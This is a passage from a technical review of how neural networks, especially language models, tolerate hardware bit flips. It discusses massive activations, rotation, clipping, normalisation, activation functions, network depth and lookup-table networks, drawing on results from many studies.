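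### Why they form

Massive activations usually appear suddenly, in a single layer, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that certain early feed-forward blocks strongly amplify inputs that point in one direction. The input for a text's first token almost always points that way, whatever the token is. A late block then adds values of the opposite sign, which cancels the massive activations before the model produces its output. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single input channel of the amplifying block controls whether the massive activations appear.

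Researchers have several explanations for why training produces extreme activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues think models need constants and store them in tokens that carry little meaning. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) instead explains extreme activations as a way to keep training stable. Tokens that attract a lot of attention also receive very large training signals, and a large running vector weakens those signals.

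Whatever purpose extreme activations serve, models can work without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of models with 7 billion weights, changing one design or training choice at a time.

| Change | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice as much training text | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
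| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 153 | 10.0 |

Weight decay is a training rule that constantly pulls all weights slightly towards zero. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, confirmed its effect in smaller models. The overall size of the activations kept growing when they switched weight decay off partway through training, and declined when they left it on. They also cite a model with 1.4 billion weights that developed none of the usual outliers because its developers had replaced the standard training algorithm.

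Chance determines which channels become extreme. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of the model Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. No channel was among the three most extreme in more than one version. Two models with the same architecture and training data may therefore have their most sensitive weights in different places.

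Extra normalisation doesn't always keep activations small. Owen and colleagues note that the Gemma 3 models normalise both before and after each block, yet some of their activations exceed 65,536, which is more than FP16 can represent.

### Collapses traced to extreme channels

The most direct evidence that extreme activations magnify bit flips comes from Liu and Chen's *Rotated Robustness*, in which 26 of 500 runs of an INT8 version of OPT-125M collapsed. Each run contained many flips, so Liu and Chen narrowed the cause of some of the collapses down to single bits. All these bits belonged to weights fed by channel 706. Its activations reached about 6, while those of neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

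They then examined one such bit in each of three models. In all three cases it was the highest bit of an INT8 weight.

| Model | Normal perplexity | Perplexity after one flip | Largest activation in the channel | Channel's rank in its layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 7.81 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 9.44 | 1st of 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 141 | 1st of 3,584 |

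If the size of a channel's activations were unrelated to the damage, three ranks this high would be almost impossible by chance. But three bits are a small sample, and Liu and Chen may have found them through a separate search, since in the two larger models these single flips did more damage than any of 1,000 runs with random flips. If that search favoured extreme channels, the high ranks would be weak evidence of a link. In Llama-2-7B, the channel, number 1512, is not one of the two with massive activations.

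An extreme channel is also not enough to make a flip disastrous. In the affected layer of OPT-125M, channel 706 feeds 3,072 weights. At the experiment's error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, these weights average about 0.9 highest-bit flips per run, so roughly 60% of runs should include at least one, but only 5.2% of runs collapsed. Most large errors in this channel must therefore do limited harm, perhaps because the outputs they reach matter less.

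### Spreading the extreme channels

Liu and Chen also tested whether a model becomes more robust when its extreme channels are spread out. They used a rotation, a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Inserting it into a linear layer changes nothing in exact arithmetic:

Y = XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The layer now receives the rotated activations XQ and stores the rotated weights QᵀW. For two channels, one such rotation turns the activations (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), so (6, 0) becomes about (4.2, 4.2). Repeating this step over more channels spreads the value further. An activation of size x spread evenly over n channels contributes x/√n to each. The extreme channel in Qwen2.5-7B, which peaks at 141, would contribute about 3 to each of 2,048 channels.

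A rotation does not remove the error, however. If every weight has the same small chance p of an error of size ΔW, the average squared error in an output is about

p × ΔW² × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

Rotations leave the sum of squared activations unchanged. If a layer has one activation of 6 and 767 of 0.2, a rotation that spread them perfectly evenly would make all 768 about 0.3. The worst bit flip would then do a twentieth as much damage as before, and a typical flip about one and a half times as much. This replaces rare large errors with frequent small ones, which networks usually tolerate better.

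Liu and Chen ran four INT8 models 1,000 times each at an error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, with and without the rotation. They counted a run as collapsed if perplexity rose above 100.

| Model | Average flips per run | Collapsed runs, original | Worst perplexity, original | Worst perplexity, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.9 million | 2 | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 | 12.2 |
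| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 | 8.4 |

No rotated model collapsed. The original Qwen2.5-7B had collapsed 34 times, so its drop to zero could not be chance. The other three original models had each collapsed only once or twice, so their drops to zero could be chance.

The original versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B have the same number format and received almost the same number of flips, yet Qwen collapsed 34 times as often. By the critical-bit model, Qwen has about 115 critical bits and Llama about 3, out of roughly 52 billion in each. The Llama estimate is based on a single collapse and could be as high as 19. The peak activation in Qwen's traced channel is also 15 times that in Llama's, which fits the amplification formula. But OPT-125M collapsed more often than either model even though its traced channel has the lowest peak activation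 of the three, so peak activation alone does not predict how fragile a model is.

Liu and Chen tested deliberately chosen bit flips on eight models with 125 million to 14 billion weights. The original models all exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 flips. After rotation, six of the eight stayed below that level through 100 flips. The other two, OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, exceeded it at 79 and 99 flips.

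These results alone do not prove that extreme activations were the cause. After rotating the weights, Liu and Chen had to convert them to INT8 again. A rotation also spreads out unusually large weights, so the new INT8 steps may be finer and each flip may change a weight by less. The rotation could therefore have reduced ΔW as well as x. Another defence, which reroutes some of the model's connections and uses no rotation, also prevented every collapse in the random trials.

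A further test by Liu and Chen gives stronger evidence. Their rotation mixes the most extreme channels most thoroughly, and they compared it with a version that applied the same amount of mixing to randomly picked channels. The two versions performed almost equally well without faults, but the random one was more fragile in all 12 comparisons. After 100 chosen flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.31 when the extreme channels were mixed most and 181,000 when random channels were. The step sizes may still have differed somewhat, and the test used only chosen flips, but such a gap is hard to explain if extreme channels play no part.

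### Why Gemma-2-2B withstands flips that ruin two other models

Extreme activations may also explain a difference between model families. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used five existing search methods, each of which picked 64 bits in each of three models: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They flipped each model's 320 bits one at a time and measured the model's perplexity and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The table adds up the results of the five methods.

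| Effect of a single flip | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of 1,000 or more | 69 | 58 | 3 |
| At least 10% of accuracy lost | 85 | 123 | 5 |
| At least 50% of accuracy lost | 2 | 120 | 3 |

The last row makes Llama-2-7B look more robust than it is. The model's normal accuracy is 47%, and guessing among four answers gives 25%, so even if it were reduced to guessing, it would lose slightly less than half its accuracy.

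Gemma-2-2B's advantage also appeared in models that process both images and text. Wang and colleagues flipped the same bits in nine such models, each built on one of the three language models. In those based on Llama-2-7B, all 64 bits from the method AttentionBreaker cut accuracy by at least half. In those based on Gemma-2-2B, none of that method's bits had this effect, and only five or six from another method did. Whatever protects Gemma-2-2B seems to survive further training.

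Wang and colleagues suggest that activation outliers partly explain the difference, but they did not test this. Owen and colleagues' results fit the idea, since zeroing massive activations did far more damage to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B than to Gemma-2-2B. However, that experiment measures how much a model depends on its massive activations, which can differ from how much its channels magnify a weight error.

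Gemma-2-2B may have few critical bits, or the AttentionBreaker search method may be bad at finding them in this model. AttentionBreaker found 61 of the 69 bits that pushed Llama-2-7B's perplexity to 1,000 or more and 48 of the 58 in Mistral-7B, but none of the three in Gemma-2-2B. Without that method, the counts for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B fall to 8 and 10, closer to Gemma-2-2B's 3.

Weight sizes could matter as well. Wang and colleagues used a single INT8 step size for each weight matrix, so one unusually large weight, possibly a super weight, would enlarge the step and increase the error from every flip in that matrix. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B might be more fragile because each flip causes a larger weight error ΔW, even if their activations are no more extreme.

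Gemma-2-2B is also less than half the size of the other two models and comes from a different developer. Like Gemma 3, it has extra normalisation after each block. This normalisation could limit extreme activations, but it could also shrink an error after it occurs, which would protect the model even if its activations were as extreme as those of the other two.

Adding errors of a fixed size to randomly chosen weights in all three models, instead of flipping bits, could separate these explanations. Drawing the weights from channels with small, medium and large activations would show how damage varies with activation size, without the effects of step size or search method. If outliers explain the difference, the three models should degrade about equally when the activation x and the weight error ΔW are the same. If Gemma-2-2B still degraded less, its later layers would have to be better at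 limiting errors.

A test that needs more compute would be to train two models that differ only in how extreme their activations are, then flip the same number of random bits in each. The models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained are close to this design, but removing weight decay or adding normalisation changes other things too. Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, but normalisation limits the activations that reach the weights with or without weight decay. Researchers would therefore need to compare the activations that enter the linear layers, because those multiply a weight error.

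## Activation functions, clipping and normalisation

A bit flip ruins an answer only if the error reaches the output. The error first passes through steps that may block it, cap it, let it through or spread it to other values. Networks differ in which of these steps they have.

### One huge value in four activation functions

An activation function follows many of a network's linear layers and acts on each number separately. The table shows what four common functions do to a normal value of 0.3, and to the same value after an error turns it into 10³⁰ or −10³⁰.

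| Function | Rule | 0.3 becomes | 10³⁰ becomes | −10³⁰ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | x if positive, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 10³⁰ | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard sigmoid | x/6 + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| Tanh | (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)) | 0.29 | 1 | −1 |

ReLU blocks the negative error but passes the positive one through unchanged. The other three functions cap both, so the next layer receives a wrong value of ordinary size. Most language models use GELU or SiLU, smooth variants of ReLU that also let large positive values through almost unchanged.

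None of these functions removes a NaN, which a flip in the highest exponent bit can produce from a number between 1 and 2. Yang, in *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models*, shows how a NaN spreads in a language model. A NaN in a weight makes one of the layer's outputs NaN for every token. Every sum in the next layer then includes a NaN, so all of that layer's activations become NaN. A NaN in a single computed value affects only one token's activations in the next layer.

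### A U-Net with three activation functions

Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe trained three versions of a U-Net, a convolutional network that labels every pixel of an image, on road scenes for self-driving cars. One version used ReLU, one used sigmoid and one used hard sigmoid. They described this work in *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) and published more detailed results in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025).

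Each version had 31 million parameters in FP32. The team flipped one bit at a time, 1,550 times in each group of parameters (one layer's weights, for example), and measured the share of pixels whose label changed. They repeated the test after pruning the networks (removing the least useful channels), and again after converting the pruned networks to integers.

| Average share of pixels changed by one flip | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
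|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, FP32 | 4.21% | 2.55% | 2.30% |
| Pruned, FP32 | 6.16% | 2.87% | 3.36% |
| Pruned, integers | 0.76% | 0.14% | 0.24% |

The bounded functions did better in every version, but the comparison after pruning overstates their advantage. The pruned ReLU network kept only 0.32 million parameters, while the other two kept about 1.4 million each. A flip is more likely to hit an important parameter when the network has fewer spare ones.

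In all three FP32 networks, flips in the highest exponent bit did the most damage. The results for that bit show which errors the bounded functions stop.

| Full network, FP32 | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed by a flip in the highest exponent bit | 35.5% | 17.9% | 15.0% |
| Parameters that such a flip turns into NaN | 8.1% | 14.5% | 11.4% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 27.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

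A NaN usually ruins most of the image, so the second row roughly measures the harm from NaNs. The rest of the harm comes mainly from huge but finite values, and it almost disappears in the bounded networks. These networks did better overall even though more of their parameters could turn into NaN.

A bounded activation function can't limit errors that occur after it. The last layer of the U-Net adds one bias to the score of each of six classes, and each pixel is labelled with the highest-scoring class. If a flip makes a bias enormous, every pixel gets that class's label when the bias is positive, and none does when it is negative. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used the signs of the biases and the frequency of each class to predict that such a flip would change 37% of pixels in the ReLU network, 67% in the sigmoid network and 52% in the hard-sigmoid network. They measured 34%, 70% and 53%.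 The bounded networks were more fragile in this layer because more of their biases happened to be positive.

The networks in the comparison differed in more than their activation functions. Each learned its own weights, and those with bounded functions trained for 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 200 for ReLU. The networks with bounded functions also labelled images slightly less accurately. The breakdown by type of error is therefore better evidence for the effect of bounded functions than the overall averages.

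### Batch-normalisation scales near 1

The most sensitive parameters in all three networks were the scales in the batch-normalisation layers. Batch normalisation adjusts each channel by

y = γ × (x − m) / s + β

where m and s are the channel's mean and standard deviation, recorded during training, and γ and β are a learned scale and a learned shift.

*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024), by the same team, explains why γ is so fragile. In the full ReLU network, every γ value lay between 0.1 and 2. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns those of 1 or more into NaN or infinity, and turns 0.1 into about 3 × 10³⁷. Dividing by a small s can then make the result too large for FP32.

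One layer of the pruned network supports this explanation. Some of its scales were between 2 and 3, so their highest exponent bit was already 1 and flipping it made them tiny. Flips in that bit did less harm in this layer than in others, while flips in the next four bits did more, because they made the scales larger.

When γ is positive, batch normalisation keeps the sign of a huge error, so ReLU blocks the error if a flip enlarges a negative bias. As a result, flips in the highest exponent bit changed more pixels in layers where a larger share of the biases was positive. That share ranged from 9% in two encoder layers, which shrink the image, to 94% in the last decoder layer before the output, where the image is back at full size.

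The team then removed the batch-normalisation scales by folding them into the layer before. The new weights and biases are

w′ = γw / s and b′ = γ(b − m) / s + β

Folding needs no retraining and does not change what the network computes, but it does change how the network responds to bit flips. After folding, flips in the convolutional weights did less harm, and the deepest layers, where only NaNs and infinities had caused errors, stopped causing any. Flips in the biases did more harm, because folding had made the biases larger. All 32 biases in the first layer were between −1 and 1 before folding. Afterwards, 17 were outside that range, where an exponent flip can be more dangerous.

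These scales matter less under random flips than they appear to from the averages, because the team injected as many faults into a small group of scales as into a table of millions of weights. The U-Net has about 6,000 scales, counted from its layer sizes, so only about one random flip in 5,000 would hit one.

### Cutting off extreme activations

Clipping limits activations to a set range. This can protect a network from bit flips and also show how they cause damage. If a network recovers when only its extreme activations are removed and its corrupted weights are left unchanged, most of the damage must have passed through those activations.

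Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, flipped random bits in the stored weights of AlexNet and VGG16 versions that classify small photographs. They found that higher bit-flip rates produced much larger activations. They then replaced ReLU with a version that keeps values between 0 and a threshold T and sets everything else to 0.

At a bit error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, AlexNet averaged 51.2% accuracy without clipping and 69.4% with it, close to its normal 72.8%. Clipping helped the worst runs even more. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, one run without clipping fell to 13.7%, while the worst run with clipping stayed near normal.

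Clipping raised VGG16's accuracy by about 69 percentage points at an error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The network's normal accuracy is 82.8%, so its accuracy without clipping was at most about 13%. VGG16 was far more fragile than AlexNet without clipping, but both networks scored at least 69% with it. Most of the difference between them at this error rate seems to have come from extreme activations.

VGG16 gained almost as much at 10⁻⁵, so the clipped network still worked at 20 times the error rate that ruined the original. Since both had the same weights, clipping alone must account for the gain.

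The best thresholds were lower than the largest activation in the fault-free network, because catching more errors outweighed the harm of clipping a few correct values. Yet in the AlexNet layer that Hoang and colleagues examined most closely, even a threshold above all correct values was much better than none.

### Why language models need different limits

Activation limits designed for image classifiers work less well in language models. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared three earlier methods with their own on seven language models and three question sets. They injected computation faults into the outputs of linear layers and counted an answer as silently corrupted only if its meaning became wrong.

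| Method | Where it limits values | Average silent corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | after activation functions | 2.83% |
| Global Clipper | linear layers in attention | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks | 0.81% |
| FT2 | all layers judged critical | 0.25% |

FT2 reduced silent corruption by 92.92% on average compared with unprotected models. It also replaces NaNs with zero, so clipping does not account for the whole reduction. Most of the harmful faults in these experiments must have produced NaNs or values outside the expected range.

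The earlier methods failed partly because they left important layers unprotected. To find these layers, Sun, Zhu and colleagues protected every linear layer of the language model GPT-J-6B except one, and repeated this for each type of layer. Silent corruption was 0.75% to 1.82% when the unprotected layer was the value layer (which supplies the content that attention combines), the output layer of attention or the last layer of the feed-forward block. It was 0.29% to 0.38% when the unprotected layer was a layer that computes attention scores or the first layer of the feed-forward block.

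They concluded from such results that a layer is critical if no activation function or scaling step comes before the next linear layer. They argue that these steps shrink extreme values. This is only half true of activation functions, since ReLU, GELU and SiLU all let large positive values through. The test itself may also explain part of the result, because when the first feed-forward layer was unprotected, the last one still had its limits and could catch the error one step later.

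The earlier methods also failed because they usually replace an extreme value with zero or another small number. This does little harm in an image classifier, where healthy activations are small. But some healthy activations in language models are in the thousands, and Llama-2-7B depends on a few of them. FT2 therefore reduces an extreme value to the limit instead of removing it.

### Whether large healthy activations force looser limits

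A limit has to be higher than the healthy values in its layer, or it damages correct answers. When Sun, Zhu and colleagues protected OPT-6.7B with limits measured on the wrong kind of text, the model lost 1.09% to 1.81% of its correct answers even without faults. They compare this with silent corruption rates of 0.92% to 3.03% in unprotected models. But those rates apply only when a fault occurs, while a bad limit applies to every answer. Since hardware faults are rare, limits that are too tight could easily do more harm than the faults.

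FT2 measures its limits while the model produces the first token of an answer, then doubles them. Without this margin, the limits made Qwen2-7B less reliable on mathematics problems than no protection at all. Limits between 1.25 and 2.5 times the measured range sharply reduced silent corruption, and the exact multiple made little difference. A moderately loose limit still works well because the most harmful flips usually produce values far beyond it.

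Clipping could leave larger errors in a layer with massive activations. Suppose the largest healthy value is 2,600, about as large as in Llama-2-7B, and the clipping limit is twice that, 5,200. In FP16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.01 into 655, which is below the limit and so isn't clipped. In BF16, the same flip gives about 3 × 10³⁶, which clipping reduces to 5,200. Both errors would be far larger than the ordinary values around them.

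Large activations in fault-free runs force looser limits, but perhaps only in a few layers. FT2 stores separate limits for each protected layer, so a layer with extreme activations need not weaken the protection elsewhere. Its good results in FP16 suggest that such layers cause few of the remaining errors. To check this, researchers would need to compare the errors that remain in layers with and without massive activations.

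### Activation precision in binary transformers

Storing activations in fewer bits also limits how an error can spread. In *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested language models with one-bit weights. Each weight is −1 or 1 multiplied by a scale that many weights share, so a flip changes only the weight's sign. The team did not flip bits in the scales.

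One of the models, BIT, sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It has about 85 million one-bit weights, so at a bit error rate of 10% about 8.5 million of them flip.

| BIT activations | Normal accuracy | Accuracy lost at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 90% | 12% |
| 4 bits | 90% | 7% |
| 1 bit | 85% | 3.7% |

A second model, BinaryBERT, also tolerated errors better with fewer activation bits, on a different task. At the 10% rate, its accuracy fell to 66% with 4-bit activations and to 50%, no better than guessing, with 8-bit ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that the same weight errors cause larger changes when activations have more bits. Coarse rounding may also erase some small errors.

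The advantage of fewer bits appeared only at high error rates. Below 2%, BIT was most accurate with 8-bit activations. Even at 10%, the 1-bit version probably scored lower than the 4-bit one, because it had started five points behind. Besides activation precision, the versions also differ in their quantisation settings, which are partly learned.

ReLU can make the damage worse when an error consists of many small changes. In both models, errors in the first feed-forward layer did the most harm. More than two thirds of that layer's normal outputs are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. Weight errors changed the signs of some outputs, so ReLU let the wrong set of values through. In GPT-J-6B, the same layer was one of the less critical ones when a fault hit a single value. The size and number of errors can therefore change which parts of a transformer are fragile.

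### How normalisation caps one value and shrinks the others

The normalisation in language models works differently from batch normalisation. Batch normalisation uses a mean and standard deviation recorded during training, so a fault in one image cannot change them. Most language models instead calculate the divisor afresh for each token, often with root-mean-square normalisation:

yᵢ = gᵢ × xᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

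Here n is the number of channels and gᵢ is a learned scale. A corrupted value enters the sum and changes the result for every channel.

If a token has 4,096 channels, each with a value of 1 or −1, the mean of the squares is 1 and so is the divisor. A fault that changes one value to 10,000 raises the mean to about 24,400 and the divisor to about 156. With all the scales set to 1, the corrupted value comes out as 64 and the others as 0.0064 or −0.0064.

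| Corrupted value before normalisation | Corrupted value after | Size of each other value after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 54 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000,000 | 64 | 0.000064 |

Normalisation limits the corrupted value to at most 64, as it does for massive activations in Llama-2-7B. But it also shrinks the other 4,095 values towards zero, which removes most of the information about that token. If the corrupted value exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁹ before normalisation, its square overflows FP32, so the divisor becomes infinite and every finite value becomes zero.

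The error can also last, because each block normalises only a copy of a token's running vector. If a fault puts 10,000 into the vector itself, the value stays there, and normalisation shrinks the other channels in the copy that each later block receives. Massive activations have the same effect without a fault, but they occur at a few particular tokens, where the model has learned to work with them. It has not been trained to handle an error at an arbitrary token.

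### Fragile layers before normalisation

*ReaLM* links this effect to differences in fragility between the layers of a language model. In its tests, the output layer of attention and the last layer of the feed-forward block were far more fragile than the other linear layers. Their results go into the running vector just before it is normalised. If an error doubles the divisor used in that normalisation, for example, the other values come out at half their correct size.

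*ReaLM* tests only computation faults. It assumes memory is protected and simulates timing errors, which tend to affect the higher bits of a result.

It also reports a trade-off between the size and frequency of errors, so a layer may tolerate many small errors but only a few large ones. The normalisation formula can produce this trade-off because it squares each value. In the example with 4,096 channels, one value of 10,000 shrinks the others to 0.0064. If the same total were spread over 100 channels, with a value of 100 in each, the others would shrink only to 0.064.

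Normalisation may not be the only reason these layers are fragile. Huang and colleagues found that layers that reduce the number of channels amplify errors, and the last feed-forward layer both reduces the number of channels and feeds into normalisation. But channel reduction cannot be the whole explanation either, because FT2's critical layers include one in Llama-style models that increases the number of channels. They also include the value layer, which is not directly followed by normalisation. An extreme value from either of these layers can still pass through another linear layer into the running vector. All these findings could be explained if a layer is fragile whenever its errors can reach normalisation without first being capped.

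*ReaLM* compares layers in the same trained model, which rules out differences in training or task as explanations, but it did not test the model without normalisation. Removing normalisation would break the model, so researchers could instead record each divisor in a fault-free run and reuse it after injecting a fault. If the shrinking of the other values causes the damage, most of the damage should disappear.

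### What this means for whole architectures

The clipping and folding experiments come closest to changing one feature alone, because they use the same trained network. Clipping let VGG16 work at no less than 20 times the error rate, so activation limits could explain large differences in tolerance between networks that produce extreme values. They probably explain less of the 1,500-fold spread in the Ares comparison, where the fixed-point weights could not become huge.

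Normalisation may make transformers and convolutional networks fail in different ways, though neither kind of network is clearly safer. In a convolutional network with ReLU and batch normalisation, a huge positive value can keep growing from layer to layer. In a transformer, normalisation caps the value but shrinks the token's other values.

These features also cannot explain why models that share them differ in fault tolerance. Yang reports that language models with similar architectures tolerated faults to different degrees on a question-answering test. Their weights and activations were distributed differently, which Yang attributes to differences in training data and methods.

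## Depth, layer shape and mixture-of-experts routing

Networks with the same number format and activation functions can still differ in the width and number of their layers, and some use only part of their weights for each input. Any of these differences could change how much harm a bit flip does.

### The expected error in one neuron

In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar and colleagues calculate how far random flips shift the output of a single neuron (one output of a layer). The neuron multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the products, and every weight bit flips independently with probability p. The expected squared error is the square of the change in output, averaged over many runs. For weights stored as B-bit integers, it equals

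p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × (x₁² + … + xₙ²) + p² × (x₁(1 + 2w₁) + … + xₙ(1 + 2wₙ))²

The first term measures random scatter. In INT8, (4^B − 1)/3 is 21,845, and the highest bit contributes about three quarters of that. The second term measures a systematic shift, which arises because flips push large weights towards zero more often than away from it.

If the n inputs are similar in size, the scatter grows in proportion to n, while the shift can grow with n². If only k of the inputs are non-zero, k replaces n, so sparse activations reduce the error. Bacellar and colleagues use the n² term to explain why wide layers are fragile.

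That explanation leaves out the p² in the same term. Suppose all inputs are 1 and a flip with probability p always changes a weight by the same amount d. The scatter is then npd² and the shift is n²p²d², which is np times as large. With 1,024 inputs and an error rate of 10⁻⁵, np is about 0.01, so the shift adds only about 1% to the expected squared error, even though all the errors in this example have the same sign.

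Bacellar and colleagues tested the effect of width on small FP32 networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). At an error rate of 10⁻⁵, a digit-recognition network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% accuracy, while one with 64 remained robust. This may simply be because more bits flip in the wide network. With 784 pixels as input and ten digits as output, it has about 814,000 parameters, compared with 51,000 in the narrow one. On average, the highest exponent bit flips in about eight parameters of the wide network and 0.5 of the narrow one. Each hidden neuron has 784 inputs in both networks, so the number of inputs per neuron differs only in the output layer.

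Their test of sparsity comes closer to separating the effect of shape from that of size. They compared networks that took up the same number of bits but had between 0% and 99% of their connections removed, and those with at least 90% removed consistently did best. But a sparse network must also store the positions of its remaining weights, and the team describes flips only in weights and lookup tables. The positions may have stayed intact, in which case the sparse networks received fewer flips.

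### Measuring the error against the signal

An error matters less if the correct output is also large. In *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) therefore divide the typical error in a layer by the normal spread of its values. They treat weights, activations and errors as independent random numbers that follow a bell curve around zero. In a convolutional layer with N weights, one corrupted weight then causes a relative error of about

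σ / √N

where σ is the size of the weight error compared with a typical weight. If a layer has twice as many weights, twice as many flips hit it, but each one adds half as much squared error. By this formula, the total relative error of a layer does not depend on its width.

This cancellation works for integers, where many moderate errors add up. In FP32, a single exponent flip can outweigh everything else in the network, so spreading the effect over more weights does not help, and the number of flips determines the outcome.

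The cancellation also requires σ to stay the same, but it may not in the Ares comparison, which uses a single fixed-point format. Neurons with more inputs usually have smaller weights, so a flip of the same absolute size would be larger relative to VGG16's weights than to LeNetCNN's. This could have made VGG16 more fragile, in addition to its greater number of flips, but Reagen and colleagues did not test it.

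### Whether errors grow with depth

For depth, Bacellar and colleagues use a simple model. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by a factor λ, and flips in the layer's own weights add a new squared error ν. After layer l, the squared error is

eₗ² ≈ λ² × eₗ₋₁² + ν

and after L layers it is

e_L² = ν × (1 − λ^(2L)) / (1 − λ²)

If λ is below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off at ν/(1 − λ²). If λ is 1, errors add up and the total is Lν. If λ is above 1, the total grows exponentially. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of ν.

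| Layers | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 6 | 18 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 32 | 266,000 |

Bacellar and colleagues tested networks with one to six layers and found that deeper ones failed at lower error rates. They see this as confirmation that errors grow from layer to layer. But deeper networks also have more weights, so the same error rate produces more errors. If each added layer has 256 neurons like the first, the six-layer digit network has 2.6 times as many parameters as the one-layer network. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of errors growing between layers from the effect of having more errors.

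Huang, Xue and colleagues conclude the opposite, that depth does not generally affect fault tolerance. In their model, each layer multiplies the error and the correct values by about the same factor, so the relative error stays constant. They checked this by flipping bits in different layers of VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18 at an error rate of 10⁻⁶. The relative error varied only slightly from layer to layer, whichever layer it started in.

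Their rule for combining errors limits this conclusion, because the squared relative errors from different layers add up. Ten equally affected layers therefore cause ten times the squared error of one, as in Bacellar and colleagues' model with λ = 1. A single error does not grow as it passes through the network, but a deeper network has more places where errors can start.

Neither model describes exponent flips well. Bacellar and colleagues leave infinities and NaNs out of their floating-point formula. Even among finite values, one error of 10³⁶ in a million runs would dominate the average squared error, so the average does not show how often a network fails. Huang, Xue and colleagues assume that errors follow a bell curve, an assumption that suits integers better.

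### Networks made of lookup tables

The networks that survived longest in Bacellar and colleagues' tests use small lookup tables instead of weights. Each node takes a few inputs that are 0 or 1, reads them as an address in its table, and outputs the bit stored there. A node with six inputs has a table of 64 bits. At the end, the network counts the ones among the nodes assigned to each class and picks the class with the most.

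The team tested these networks on digits, pictures of clothing, spoken keywords and the sounds of faulty machines. At an error rate of 10⁻³, the lookup networks lost almost no accuracy, while FP32 and FP16 networks lost about 62% on average. The lookup networks lost 2% with 10% of all bits flipped and 8% with 20% flipped. Ordinary convolutional networks collapsed at 1%, the lowest rate in that comparison.

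A lookup node's output depends on one stored bit at a time, while an ordinary neuron's output depends on every bit of every weight with a non-zero input. This difference matters more than the size of the lookup table. Bacellar and colleagues point out that one flip in a 64-bit table affects only one of 64 input patterns, but a larger table also receives more flips, and the chance that the bit in use has flipped is p whatever the table's size. The error in a lookup node's output is also limited to a 0 in place of a 1, or the reverse.

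Voting provides further protection. If each vote is wrong with probability p, the winning class on average keeps a fraction 1 − 2p of its lead. That leaves 80% of the lead at an error rate of 10%, 60% at 20% and none at 50%, where the lookup networks' accuracy fell to chance.

When more than 50% of the bits were flipped, networks with an even number of layers partly recovered. If every stored bit flips, the first layer outputs the opposite bits, so the second layer looks up the opposite addresses in a table whose bits are also flipped. The two changes often cancel because trained tables tend to store opposite bits at opposite addresses.

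These results come from small networks. Bacellar and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace a large convolutional network or a transformer.

### What skip connections do

A skip connection adds the input x of a layer or block to its output F(x), so the next layer receives x + F(x). ResNets have a skip connection around every few layers, and transformer layers add their outputs to a running vector in the same way. VGG networks have no skip connections.

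Skip connections can both limit and preserve an error. If a fault disturbs F(x), the original x still gets through. But if x already contains an error e, the next block passes on

x + e + F(x + e)

and e stays in the vector unless a later block happens to cancel it. When F reacts only weakly to the error, λ in the depth model is close to 1.

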